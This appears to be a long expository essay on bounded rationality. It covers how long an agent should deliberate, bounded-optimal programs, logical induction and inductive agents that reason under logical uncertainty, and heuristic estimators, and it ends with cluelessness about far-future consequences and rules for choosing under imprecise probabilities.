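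A deliberation ladder of the kind Bostrom described could be even worse. Suppose it has no top, and each hour of thought adds 5 units of value to your choice but uses up 1. Stopping after n hours is then worth 4n, so stopping later would always be better. But if you never stop, you never act, and you gain nothing.

Whether returns fall depends on how value is spread over the things an agent might examine. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) simulates an agent that inspects a million options in random order until it finds one that is good enough. Each extra bit of searching improved the outcome by less than the one before, and the total number of options made no difference as long as their values followed the same pattern. A simpler rule, drawing options at random and keeping the best, shows why. The values in the simulation are the squares of numbers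 spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this rule gets an average of about 0.83 from 10 draws, 0.98 from 100 and 0.998 from 1,000, whether there are a million options or a billion.

But if one option in a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, an agent who draws 1,000 times has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and the next draw is about as likely to succeed as the first. Decisive considerations are often closer to this case, because nearly all the expected value lies in a few possibilities and ruling out others barely helps the agent find them.

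An agent can still learn from its failures. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an even chance that it can answer the question and that, if it can, each hour of work has a 5 per cent chance of success. Every failed hour makes it more likely that the agent cannot answer the question. With stakes of 100, it should give up after 28 hours, when it is about 81 per cent sure that it will never find the answer. With stakes of 1,000,000, it should give up after 211 hours. So an agent facing enormous stakes can have good reason to stop, provided it takes seriously the possibility that it will never succeed.

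The loss from delay can also rise with the stakes. If each hour of delay loses 1 per cent of the stakes, the agent in the table should stop after three hours in both cases, since gains and losses grow together. Russell and Subramanian add that the hourly loss cannot stay fixed forever in any real situation, because utilities have a finite range. A constant hourly loss is a useful approximation only over short periods, and it is least reliable when the formula gives a thinking time of decades.

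### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think also takes thought. An agent that wants to know whether another hour of thought is worthwhile has to estimate what the hour would achieve, and could then ask how much effort to put into the estimate. Economists run into the same regress when they explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure. If people cannot find the best act, it is unclear why they could find the best procedure.

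The economist Barton Lipman tried to solve this problem in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He describes someone who can take either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She can see the number but does not know whether it is prime. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, finding out is worth up to $50 to her, because it would raise her expected winnings from $100 to $150. If she knows that someone picked the number at random, finding out is worth only about 9 cents, because about 1 in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so she should almost certainly take the prize.

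She could work out the answer on a calculator, but she may not know how long that would take or whether the calculator can do it. She could buy a book of algorithms to help her choose a method, but then she would have to decide whether the book was worth buying. Lipman represents this as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the acts, the next adds every procedure for reducing her uncertainty about those acts, and each later layer adds procedures for reducing her uncertainty about the layer below.

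Lipman asks whether the layers ever reach a point where adding another changes nothing. Going through all the finite layers is not generally enough, because a procedure that does one computation from the first layer, one from the second, and so on without end does not belong to any of them. Lipman therefore adds new layers on top of the infinitely many already there, and proves that the series eventually stops growing. The final layer contains every procedure the agent could use to think about anything in it. The ordinary infinite series is enough if each computation has a finite set of possible results and there are limits on the number of steps and on how much uncertainty one computation can address.

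She does not have to work through these layers herself, because the theorist uses them only to describe her options. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, we can consistently assume that she takes whichever option seems best to her, since the options already include every way of improving her judgement.

This partly answers Savage's worry that accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes would lead to paradox, but it doesn't much help an agent decide what to do. Lipman proves that the final layer exists but doesn't show how to construct it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Someone who is always convinced that the next hour will reveal the answer would count as choosing optimally even if she never stopped thinking. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, so the agent can never remove all her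 uncertainty.

An agent can also escape the regress by following a rule it has not tried to justify. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which an agent makes by calculating and comparing its options, from implicitly rational ones, which are the best available however the agent arrived at them. For example, a traveller might do well by copying a more knowledgeable companion who has the same tastes. Copying takes little thought, but it works only if the companion does know more, and it is hard to know whom to copy on questions about the far future.

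### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the program that makes an agent's decisions, rather than each decision or piece of thinking. They define a bounded-optimal program as one whose expected value, over the situations the agent may face, is at least as high as that of any other program its machine can run. This standard accounts for the time spent thinking, including time spent thinking about how to think. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long scores badly because it loses on time.

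Some program always meets the standard, because a machine can run only a finite number of programs. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

They did find the best program for some much simpler agents. In one example, the agent has three ways to make a decision:

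| Method | Time needed | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the agent knows it has eight seconds, it should use the slow method. But if the deadline could fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the agent must then act on the best answer it has, or get nothing if it has none. The slow method finishes before the deadline only 30 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium method's expected value is higher, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of methods does better, so the best program never gets an answer from the slow method, even though it is the most accurate.

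An agent can also do reasonably well without knowing how likely each deadline is. It can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, keeping the best answer. Russell and Subramanian show that, in simple cases like this one, an agent doing this on a machine four times as fast always has an answer at least as good as the one from a program designed for the actual deadlines. But if there is no deadline and answers lose value with delay, the agent also needs to know when to stop. They solve this by giving it an aspiration level, much like Simon's, which someone has to calculate from how quickly answers lose value.

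Bounded optimality spares the agent the regress, but its designer still has to find the best program for the machine. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve this problem completely. Russell and Subramanian illustrated their theory with a mail-sorting machine that has to route or reject each letter before the next arrives. They also proved that a designer who does not know the best methods in advance can get close to the best program by learning them from examples.

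Learning from examples works for the sorting machine because the designer can see which letters end up in the wrong place. As Bostrom noted, nobody gets that kind of feedback on the far future. A designer choosing a program for far-future questions therefore faces much the same difficulty as the agent, since finding the best program means estimating consequences that nobody can evaluate. The designer might be able to meet a weaker standard, such as choosing a program that does well on problems with feedback and hoping it does well elsewhere. But a program's success at sorting letters or playing chess is little evidence that it gives the right amount of thought to the far future.

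Cognitive scientists apply a similar standard to people in resource-rational analysis. They ask which mental strategy would give the best results in someone's environment, given the brain's limits and the effort each strategy takes. Finding the best plan often means searching an exponentially large tree of possibilities, and the brain has very little energy for that search (Russek et al., 2025). A shortcut that looks foolish in an experiment may therefore be sensible in ordinary life. People may be so bad at stopping in knapsack problems because they are using habits that suit the problems they usually meet. Even so, that would not make those habits right for unfamiliar questions with enormous stakes.

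### When it pays to ignore evidence

A bounded agent may also do best by ignoring some of the evidence it receives. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can read a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, but reading each one slightly reduces its utility. After a certain number, the next signal is not worth reading.

Suppose each signal is right 60 per cent of the time, a correct guess earns 1 point and reading a signal loses 0.015 points. An agent that decides in advance how many signals to read, then goes with the majority, should read five, even though it will be right only about 68 per cent of the time. With 1,000 signals it would be almost certain to be right, but reading them would lose 15 times as many points as a correct guess earns.

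Memory limits have a similar effect even when reading takes no effort. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by the economist Andrea Wilson, who modelled an agent as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as signals arrive. The agent must eventually decide whether the world is good or bad, as a juror decides whether a defendant is innocent or guilty. An agent with unlimited memory would take every signal into account. Wilson showed that, when the agent expects to see many signals before deciding, the best automaton with a given number of states ignores all but two kinds, the strongest evidence for "good" and the strongest for "bad".

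The states of this automaton form a line that runs from confidence that the world is good to confidence that it is bad. The automaton rarely leaves either end once it gets there. Two automata can therefore receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions if they start in different places. Suppose the early signals point to "good" and the later ones to "bad". An automaton that starts near the "good" end may get stuck there, while one that starts closer to the middle goes on to reach the "bad" end. The order of the evidence would make no difference to an agent with unlimited memory.

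The automaton in Wilson's result discards signals because they are weak evidence, not because the question is difficult or the stakes are high. The result therefore does not mean that an agent should ignore whatever is hardest to evaluate. But the evidence about a decisive consideration is often weak, and an agent with little memory may then do better to keep its few states for stronger signals.

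Being slow to change one's mind is also less useful if the world can change. Halpern and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth +1 when the world is good and −1 when it is bad. The world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching each round, and the agent gets signals only when it takes the risk. Their automaton uses only two of the four kinds of signal. While playing safe, it occasionally tries the risky option to check whether the world has become good. With only five states, it earns an average of more than 0.4 per round. An agent that always knew whether the world was good would average 0.5, and one that chose at random would average 0.

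## What should an agent believe about a calculation it cannot finish?

Suppose an agent can have either a sure 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit, take it if it is 1, and otherwise take the 0.6. But the agent can't do this, because the calculation is almost certainly too long for any computer. The sensible choice is the 0.6, since a binary digit that nobody can predict seems to be worth 0.5. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use this bet as a test case, because a theory for bounded agents should explain why that choice is right.

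The hard part is saying what the 0.5 means, since the digit is not random.

### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

Uncertainty about a digit of pi is logical uncertainty, which more thought could remove without new observations. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit.

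In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only to implications the agent has already established. Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that an agent's probabilities need to be consistent only across the limited set of sentences it is considering. Relaxing the rule lets the agent give the digit a probability of ½, but it also allows 0.9, so it doesn't explain why the agent should take the 0.6.

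A more ambitious plan is to work out what probabilities an ideal reasoner would give to every statement of arithmetic and have the agent approximate them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these probabilities can be impossible to define within arithmetic. If the ideal reasoner gives probability 1 to exactly the true statements of arithmetic, then a formula that defined its probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Basing the probabilities on what is provable instead makes them definable, but Mercier and colleagues find that they are still not computable.

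A bounded agent therefore cannot start with ideal probabilities. The two theories below require only that its beliefs or choices improve over time.

### Prices on sentences

One traditional argument for the rules of probability treats an agent's probabilities as prices at which it will bet. If the prices break the rules, a bookmaker can put together a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the agent loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a bounded agent, because a bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can always win money from someone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power, and by counting only winnings that grow without limit. They call the result logical induction. It works like a stock market:

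- Each day, the agent puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the agent's probability for that sentence.
- In the background, a theorem prover slowly works through proofs and announces what it has proved.
- Traders look at the prices and place orders. Each trader is a computer program whose running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.
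- The theorems announced so far leave many sentences undecided, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values. A trader exploits the agent if the top of this range grows without limit over time but the bottom never falls below some fixed loss.

The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover outputs the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked $5 at most, and from then on it makes an immediate profit of 50 cents on every share it buys. Traders can also make money without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader that buys both pays 90 cents for holdings worth $1 whichever is true.

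Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm takes one more trader from a list of all possible traders, gives it a budget, and merges it into a single giant trader. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing. The search always succeeds because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. If any one trader could exploit the prices, the giant trader could too, so no trader can.

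### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove almost all their results about logical inductors by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a simple trader could get rich. For example, the price of each sentence must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The prices settle at values that obey all the ordinary rules of probability.

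Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone can prove them. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, though no proof shows this for all inputs at once. On day n, the agent has to price the claim that the program will print one of those numbers on input n. The theorem prover may take centuries to check the claim by running the program. But if the agent kept pricing such claims below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents, never risking more than $1. So the agent's price on day n must approach $1 as n grows, however long each proof takes.

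Some calculations never finish. Given an easily generated list of programs that run forever, a logical inductor may never rule out that a particular one will stop. But it learns not to expect the programs to stop within any time limit that a computer could calculate in advance.

The relevant result for the bet on pi concerns sequences that look random. Suppose an agent must price each digit in a remote series of pi's digits long before anyone can compute it, and no efficient way of picking digits from the series finds 7s more or less than 10 per cent of the time. If the agent kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader who sold the shares would gain an average of 5 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. For binary digits, the price of "this digit is 1" must approach 50 cents, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and is less than 0.6.

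In the long run, a logical inductor's current price also matches the price it expects to set after more computation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare this to a rational detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and so already believes it today.

### Learning what to choose

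A logical inductor has beliefs but does not make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues note that using its prices to choose the act with the highest expected utility raises the problem of evaluating what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. They avoid this problem in their own theory by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

In this theory, the agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, announces an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

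- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what it promised, with the total shortfall growing without limit.

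To see how these conditions settle the bet on pi, suppose the agent faces a similar bet every round. In round t it can choose a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi or a sure amount x, which varies from round to round. Avoiding overestimation does not by itself determine what the agent chooses, because an agent that always estimates 0 avoids it whichever option it takes.

We can now add the hypothesis "take x, and expect x". Taking x always yields exactly x, so the agent can never accumulate evidence against this hypothesis and may reject it only a finite number of times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn at least x on average. It could still do this by always taking x, even when x is only 0.1.

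Another hypothesis is "take the digit, and expect 0.49". If the agent cannot predict the digits, they average 0.5 over the rounds in which it tests this hypothesis. The agent then receives an average of 0.01 more per test than the hypothesis promised, so its estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument applies to hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the estimate rises to ½ in the limit.

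The agent must therefore estimate, and on average earn, at least the larger of x and ½. To do that, it must take the digit when x is below ½ and take x when x is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If x alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the agent earns an average of 0.55 per round in the long run, compared with 0.45 for always taking the sure amount and 0.5 for always taking the digit.

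Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, but slowly, reaching about 14.4 after a million rounds.

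Suppose the first hypothesis is "take the digit, and expect 1", and the sure amount is always 0.6. Once another hypothesis can afford to bid 0.6, the first must bid more than 0.6 to win a digit worth 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. Its expected number of wins in the first million rounds is below 200. The agent never stops testing this hypothesis, but the tests reduce its average reward per round very little.

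The theory provides three guarantees about average rewards in the long run:

| What one of the options offers in each round | What the agent earns on average, at least |
|---|---|
| A reward that is certain to be at least some easily computed amount | The average of those amounts |
| A random reward, drawn independently each time, whose mean is easy to compute | The average of those means |
| A reward that is fixed in advance but looks random to the agent | The average of the means it appears to have |

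The agent must also be able to identify the option easily. A reward "looks random" if the agent can do no calculation that picks out rounds in which the reward will be higher or lower than usual. The first guarantee also covers offers whose payoff depends on what the agent will choose.

The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test the hypothesis.

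### A choice that comes only once

Both theories explain why an agent that has bet on many remote digits should value the next one at about 0.5, but they are much less useful for a single decisive consideration.

Neither theory rules out any answer to a single question. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days, so it could price "this digit is 1" at 99 cents today and still meet the criterion. The conditions on a boundedly rational inductive agent also concern only the long run, so taking the digit instead of the 0.6 today would not violate them. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agent need not value the digit correctly "out-of-the-box", and that their theory cannot be used to determine what odds to accept from a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two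 primes).

The agent also cannot find out how long to wait for good beliefs. No computable rule gives, for every provable sentence and every price level below $1 (such as 99 cents), the number of days until the sentence's price stays above that level. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a rule would let a computer decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible.

Both theories also rely on feedback, as the mail-sorting machine did in the previous section. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to see its reward to compare it with the reward a hypothesis predicted. It also aims only at the reward for the current decision, ignoring any effect on later rewards. Unless someone could include an act's far-future effects in the current reward, the agent would learn to ignore them.

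The probability of a rare outcome is hard to learn from experience, even when the agent can see whether the outcome occurs. The charity described earlier would need to see the outcomes of millions of similar projects to learn, by comparing promises with results, whether a project's chance of averting a disaster is one in a million or one in 20 million.

Having many questions to learn from may not help either, if their answers depend on the same few facts. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which every sentence in a cluster is true if a certain remote digit of pi is even. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of ½. But if the fourth cluster's digit is even, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the agent looks badly biased. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that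 a logical inductor's average error goes to zero on questions whose answers arrive before it has to assign a probability to the next one, but that result doesn't apply here because the answers come too late. A thousand questions about the far future might be like one of these clusters if, say, all the answers depended on whether we live in a simulation.

"Bob will die" can be confirmed but never refuted, and the reverse is true of "Bob is immortal". "Humanity will one day give up war for good" can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because a thousand years of peace might end and a war today might be the last. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, prove that for sufficiently complex sentences, no computable scheme can give a share a value that always moves towards $1 if the sentence is true and towards $0 if it is false. A logical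 inductor still prices a sentence that its prover can neither prove nor refute, and the price settles between $0 and $1, but no proof will ever show whether that price was good.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest betting on a game instead. To defend the claim that war will end, a player would name a date, or several, after which there will be no more wars. An opponent would then name some later dates, and both would wait to see whether there was a war on any of them. The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play the defender. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this price need not equal the traders' probability that the claim is true. You might be sure that war will end and still pay little to defend the claim, because you have no idea when it will end. The game also helps only if the players can wait for the dates they name, which rules out most questions about the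 far future.

The mathematician Andrew MacFie argues in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) that we can only assess a method of assigning probabilities by scoring it over a set of questions, and that we cannot meaningfully assess uncertainty about one mathematical question on its own. The best answer to a single question is just the truth, and some very short program prints it without calculating anything. Someone has to choose the set of questions, and MacFie accepts that the choice is partly subjective. Questions about remote digits of pi clearly belong together, but it is not clear which questions belong with "Will this act make the next billion years better or worse?"

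### What to think about

A logical inductor does not direct its effort towards the question that matters, even with plenty of time. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback that it does not "think about what to think about". You cannot make their algorithm concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. It works through every possible trader, however irrelevant, and they describe its running time as abysmal. They imagine that a separate decision-making program might query a partly trained logical inductor about which facts bear on a problem, but they call the idea speculative.

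Oesterheld and colleagues go further, writing that there can be no general theory of how best to use ten hours of computing on a given problem. They compare their boundedly rational inductive agents with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, which would do well from the start but are generally hard to find. The inductive agents are much easier to design but behave sensibly only in the limit. Neither approach gives an agent facing one unfamiliar question both a procedure it can use and a reason to trust the result.

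### Estimating from arguments instead of experience

Logical induction is still a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Some newer work starts from the structure of the problem instead of a track record, which makes it better suited to one-off questions.

Mathematicians often estimate quantities this way. Among whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000, which has more than 400 million digits, roughly one in a billion is prime, so a range of a trillion of them should contain about 1,000 primes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, say we can be quite confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000, though proving it might require a calculation too long to finish.

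A heuristic estimator is a proposed algorithm for this kind of reasoning. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess at the expression's value. Suppose it has to add up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the second is 4 lowers it to 90 again. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true total of 78.

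Christiano and colleagues propose that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects the next argument to raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar condition in the long run, but an agent can apply this one to a single question today. It would be useful on Bostrom's deliberation ladders. Suppose one project looks 10 units better than another, but past reversals make you think the next consideration is equally likely to leave that estimate unchanged or to make the project look 10 units worse than the other. Your expected future estimate is then 0, so your estimate should be 0 now.

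This condition keeps an agent's guesses consistent with one another, but it doesn't make them accurate. Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring that errors average to zero over a known range of problems. They studied the problem of estimating the average product of several correlated random quantities, and showed that computing an accurate estimate of a simple kind is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. Approximate accuracy was feasible under some assumptions. A general heuristic estimator was still hypothetical when they wrote, and it would only evaluate arguments that someone else had found.

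## When may an agent leave out what matters most?

An agent that cannot estimate a consideration can leave it out and decide based on the rest. Most people treat the far future this way in everyday decisions. But if nearly all of an act's value lies in its far-future effects, it is hard to see how leaving them out could be rational.

### Two premises and two problems

The first premise is that, in most choices, far-future effects make up the vast majority of each option's expected value. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more years, and that people who settled other worlds could last 100 trillion years, until the last stars burn out. They cite Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is 1 in 100 million, so the estimate implies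 at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Ordinary acts also have a tiny chance of mattering on this scale. If you get up early, you might write a book that people still read in 2,000 years, or influence a student who later runs a country.

The second premise is that we are usually clueless about these effects. We don't know whether getting up early makes the far future better or worse, by how much, or with what probability. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman raised this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

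If both premises are true, we are clueless about the total expected value of most of our options. Thorstad and Mogensen see two problems with this. The first is paralysis, since it becomes unclear how a rational agent should act, or whether it can act rationally at all. The second is that rational choice becomes absurdly demanding, because the agent has to consider a huge number of future contingencies. They say that modelling the long-run effects of sleeping in would take several years. They accept that decisions about humanity's future may be slow and difficult, but they don't think setting an alarm clock should be.

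### Replies that leave the problems in place

Gathering evidence before acting, the obvious response to ignorance, does not end the paralysis, because gathering evidence also has unknown long-run effects. If such effects prevent an agent from justifying getting out of bed, they also prevent it from justifying staying in bed to do research. Requiring evidence first also makes ordinary choices even more demanding.

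One could also treat the far future as ordinary uncertainty. The philosopher John Broome advises people to keep to expected value theory and do their best with the probabilities. Suppose you estimate that getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of averting a future catastrophe, while getting up late has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of averting a similar one. If the catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁶ lives, getting up early is worth 1 life and getting up late is worth 100, so you should get up late. But nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁴. Thorstad and Mogensen object that this makes the choice arbitrary, and you would still need a detailed model to get the numbers.

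Some long-run effects may cancel out in expectation. If you help an elderly woman across the street, you may hold up traffic, change which children the drivers conceive that night, and so cause a future dictator to be born, but you are just as likely to prevent one. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, called this simple cluelessness and argued that it is harmless, because such effects add nothing to the difference in expected value. She was more concerned about complex cluelessness, in which the agent has evidence on both sides and doesn't know how to weigh it. For example, malaria nets save lives, which may affect population growth, and there are specific reasons to think that this will help future people and specific reasons to think it will harm them.

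Thorstad and Mogensen think that many everyday choices are of this complex kind, and they note that Greaves's own examples include how much to spend on clothes and whether to give up caffeine. You have some reason to think that getting up early will make you more productive, and that your productivity could affect the future in various ways. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all these reasons balanced, and they would have to balance almost exactly. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 1 in 10¹⁵ between the two chances amounts to 10 lives in expectation, which is more than enough to determine when you should get up.

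### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could instead treat any sufficiently small probability as zero, which would also let Pascal refuse the mugger. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting and defended it in 2019 with the following gamble. You expect to die in 1,000 days. Someone offers to toss a coin until it lands heads and then add 2 days to your life if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on, stopping after 1,000 tosses. In return, you must first give up 999 of your 1,000 days. The expected gain is 1,001 days, so if you value every day equally and maximise expected utility, you should accept. But you would then have a 7 in 8 chance of dying within ten days. Monton argues that because you live only once, you have good reason to avoid an act that will probably make your life go badly, whatever its expected utility.

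Other philosophers, including Alan Hájek and Yoaav Isaacs, doubt that such discounting can be rational. Isaacs argued in 2016 that someone who ignores small probabilities must either violate dominance or accept arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. For example, suppose you ignore any chance below one in a million, and someone offers you a penny to take a one-in-two-million risk of death. You accept, because you count the risk as zero. If you accept the same offer two million times, you stand to earn $20,000 and have about a 63 per cent chance of dying. You could avoid this by treating the whole series as one choice, but then whether you ignore a risk depends on how you group your choices.

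The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. If you ignored any chance below one in a million and considered each ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery separately, you would ignore every possible result. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) note in *Bracketing Cluelessness* that some versions of discounting reject an option that is better however things turn out, and that some rank options in a circle.

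Thorstad and Mogensen set these general doubts aside and ask whether discounting would help with the alarm clock. They think not, because the agent has to know the threshold. It cannot be as high as 1 in 1,000, since no rational person ignores every risk of that size, and nobody knows how much lower it should be. Even if someone did know, we could not tell whether the chance that getting up early changes the far future is below it. Monton's defence also has little force here. His gamble is reckless because it will almost certainly end badly, but neither getting up nor sleeping in is likely to ruin anybody's life.

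### Beliefs without precise numbers

The remaining reply gives up the idea that a clueless agent has a single probability for each outcome. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent the agent's beliefs. On some functions in the set, getting up early makes extinction less likely than sleeping in does, and on others it makes it more likely. This seems a more honest description of what we know, but the agent still has to choose. Suppose its set contains just three functions, which give its options these expected values:

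| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to work | 100 | −40 | −80 |
| Stay in bed | 20 | 40 | −30 |
| Poison pigeons in the park | −60 | −50 | 200 |

Thorstad and Mogensen review the main rules for choosing with a credal set and find fault with each. The table below shows how these rules apply to the example, along with another rule, maximality, which Mogensen discusses in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019).

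| Rule | When an act is permissible | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | It is best on at least one function | All three acts are permissible |
| Conservative | It is best on every function | No act is permissible |
| Supervaluationist | Definitely, if it is best on every function; definitely not, if it is best on none; otherwise there is no fact of the matter | No verdict on any of the acts |
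| Hurwicz | It has the highest weighted average of its best and worst expected values | With equal weights, poisoning pigeons scores 70, work 10 and bed 5 |
| Maximality | No other act is at least as good on every function and better on one | All three acts are permissible |

The liberal rule is too permissive, since it allows spending the day poisoning pigeons, which a theory of rational choice ought to rule out. The conservative rule makes almost every choice a dilemma, and the supervaluationist rule avoids both faults only by giving no answer. The Hurwicz rule gives an answer, but it uses only the extremes and ignores everything between them. For the far future, the extremes are galactic flourishing and astronomical suffering, so even everyday choices depend on the most extravagant functions in the set.

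Mogensen finds maximality plausible, and argues that it conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can. If effective altruists are clueless enough, maximality permits them to pursue their favourite project, but it also permits nearly everything else.

Kollin and colleagues reply that Thorstad and Mogensen are judging a description of belief by whether they like the choices it leads to. If our evidence doesn't support precise probabilities, an awkward decision rule doesn't change that. This is a fair defence of credal sets, but it doesn't help an agent make ordinary decisions, such as when to get up.

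### Judging how the agent decides

Thorstad and Mogensen's own answer uses a distinction that Simon drew in 1976. Substantive rationality concerns what to do, such as whether to get up or which charity to support. Procedural rationality concerns how to decide. They argue that a clueless agent can often know how it should make up its mind, even when it doesn't know which act is best. They give three cases:

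| Decision | How much evidence to gather | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away $1 billion | A great deal | Detailed models of the long-run effects of projects aimed at the far future, and of the short- and medium-run effects of ordinary projects such as those in global health |
| Giving away $500 | A little, if you cannot hand the decision to a larger organisation | The same kinds of project, with much simpler models |
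| Getting up or sleeping in | None | A simple model of the short-run effects |

The agent in the last case is using a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only some of the available information. People predicting tennis results, for example, do quite well by picking the player whose name they recognise.

One justification for heuristics is that they save effort. Suppose a $10,000 study would let you do 0.1 per cent more good with your donation. If you are donating $1 billion, that is as good as giving another $1 million, so the study is worth paying for, but if you are donating $500, it is only as good as giving another 50 cents. The value of computation uses the same comparison, applied here to the choice of a procedure.

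A heuristic can also be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even if the extra information takes no effort to use. Thorstad and Mogensen explain this with a formula from statistics:

Expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from noise that no model can remove. Bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are systematically too high or too low. Variance is how much its predictions would change if you fitted it to different data. A more complicated model usually has less bias, because it can capture more of the real pattern, but more variance, because it also fits noise in the data.

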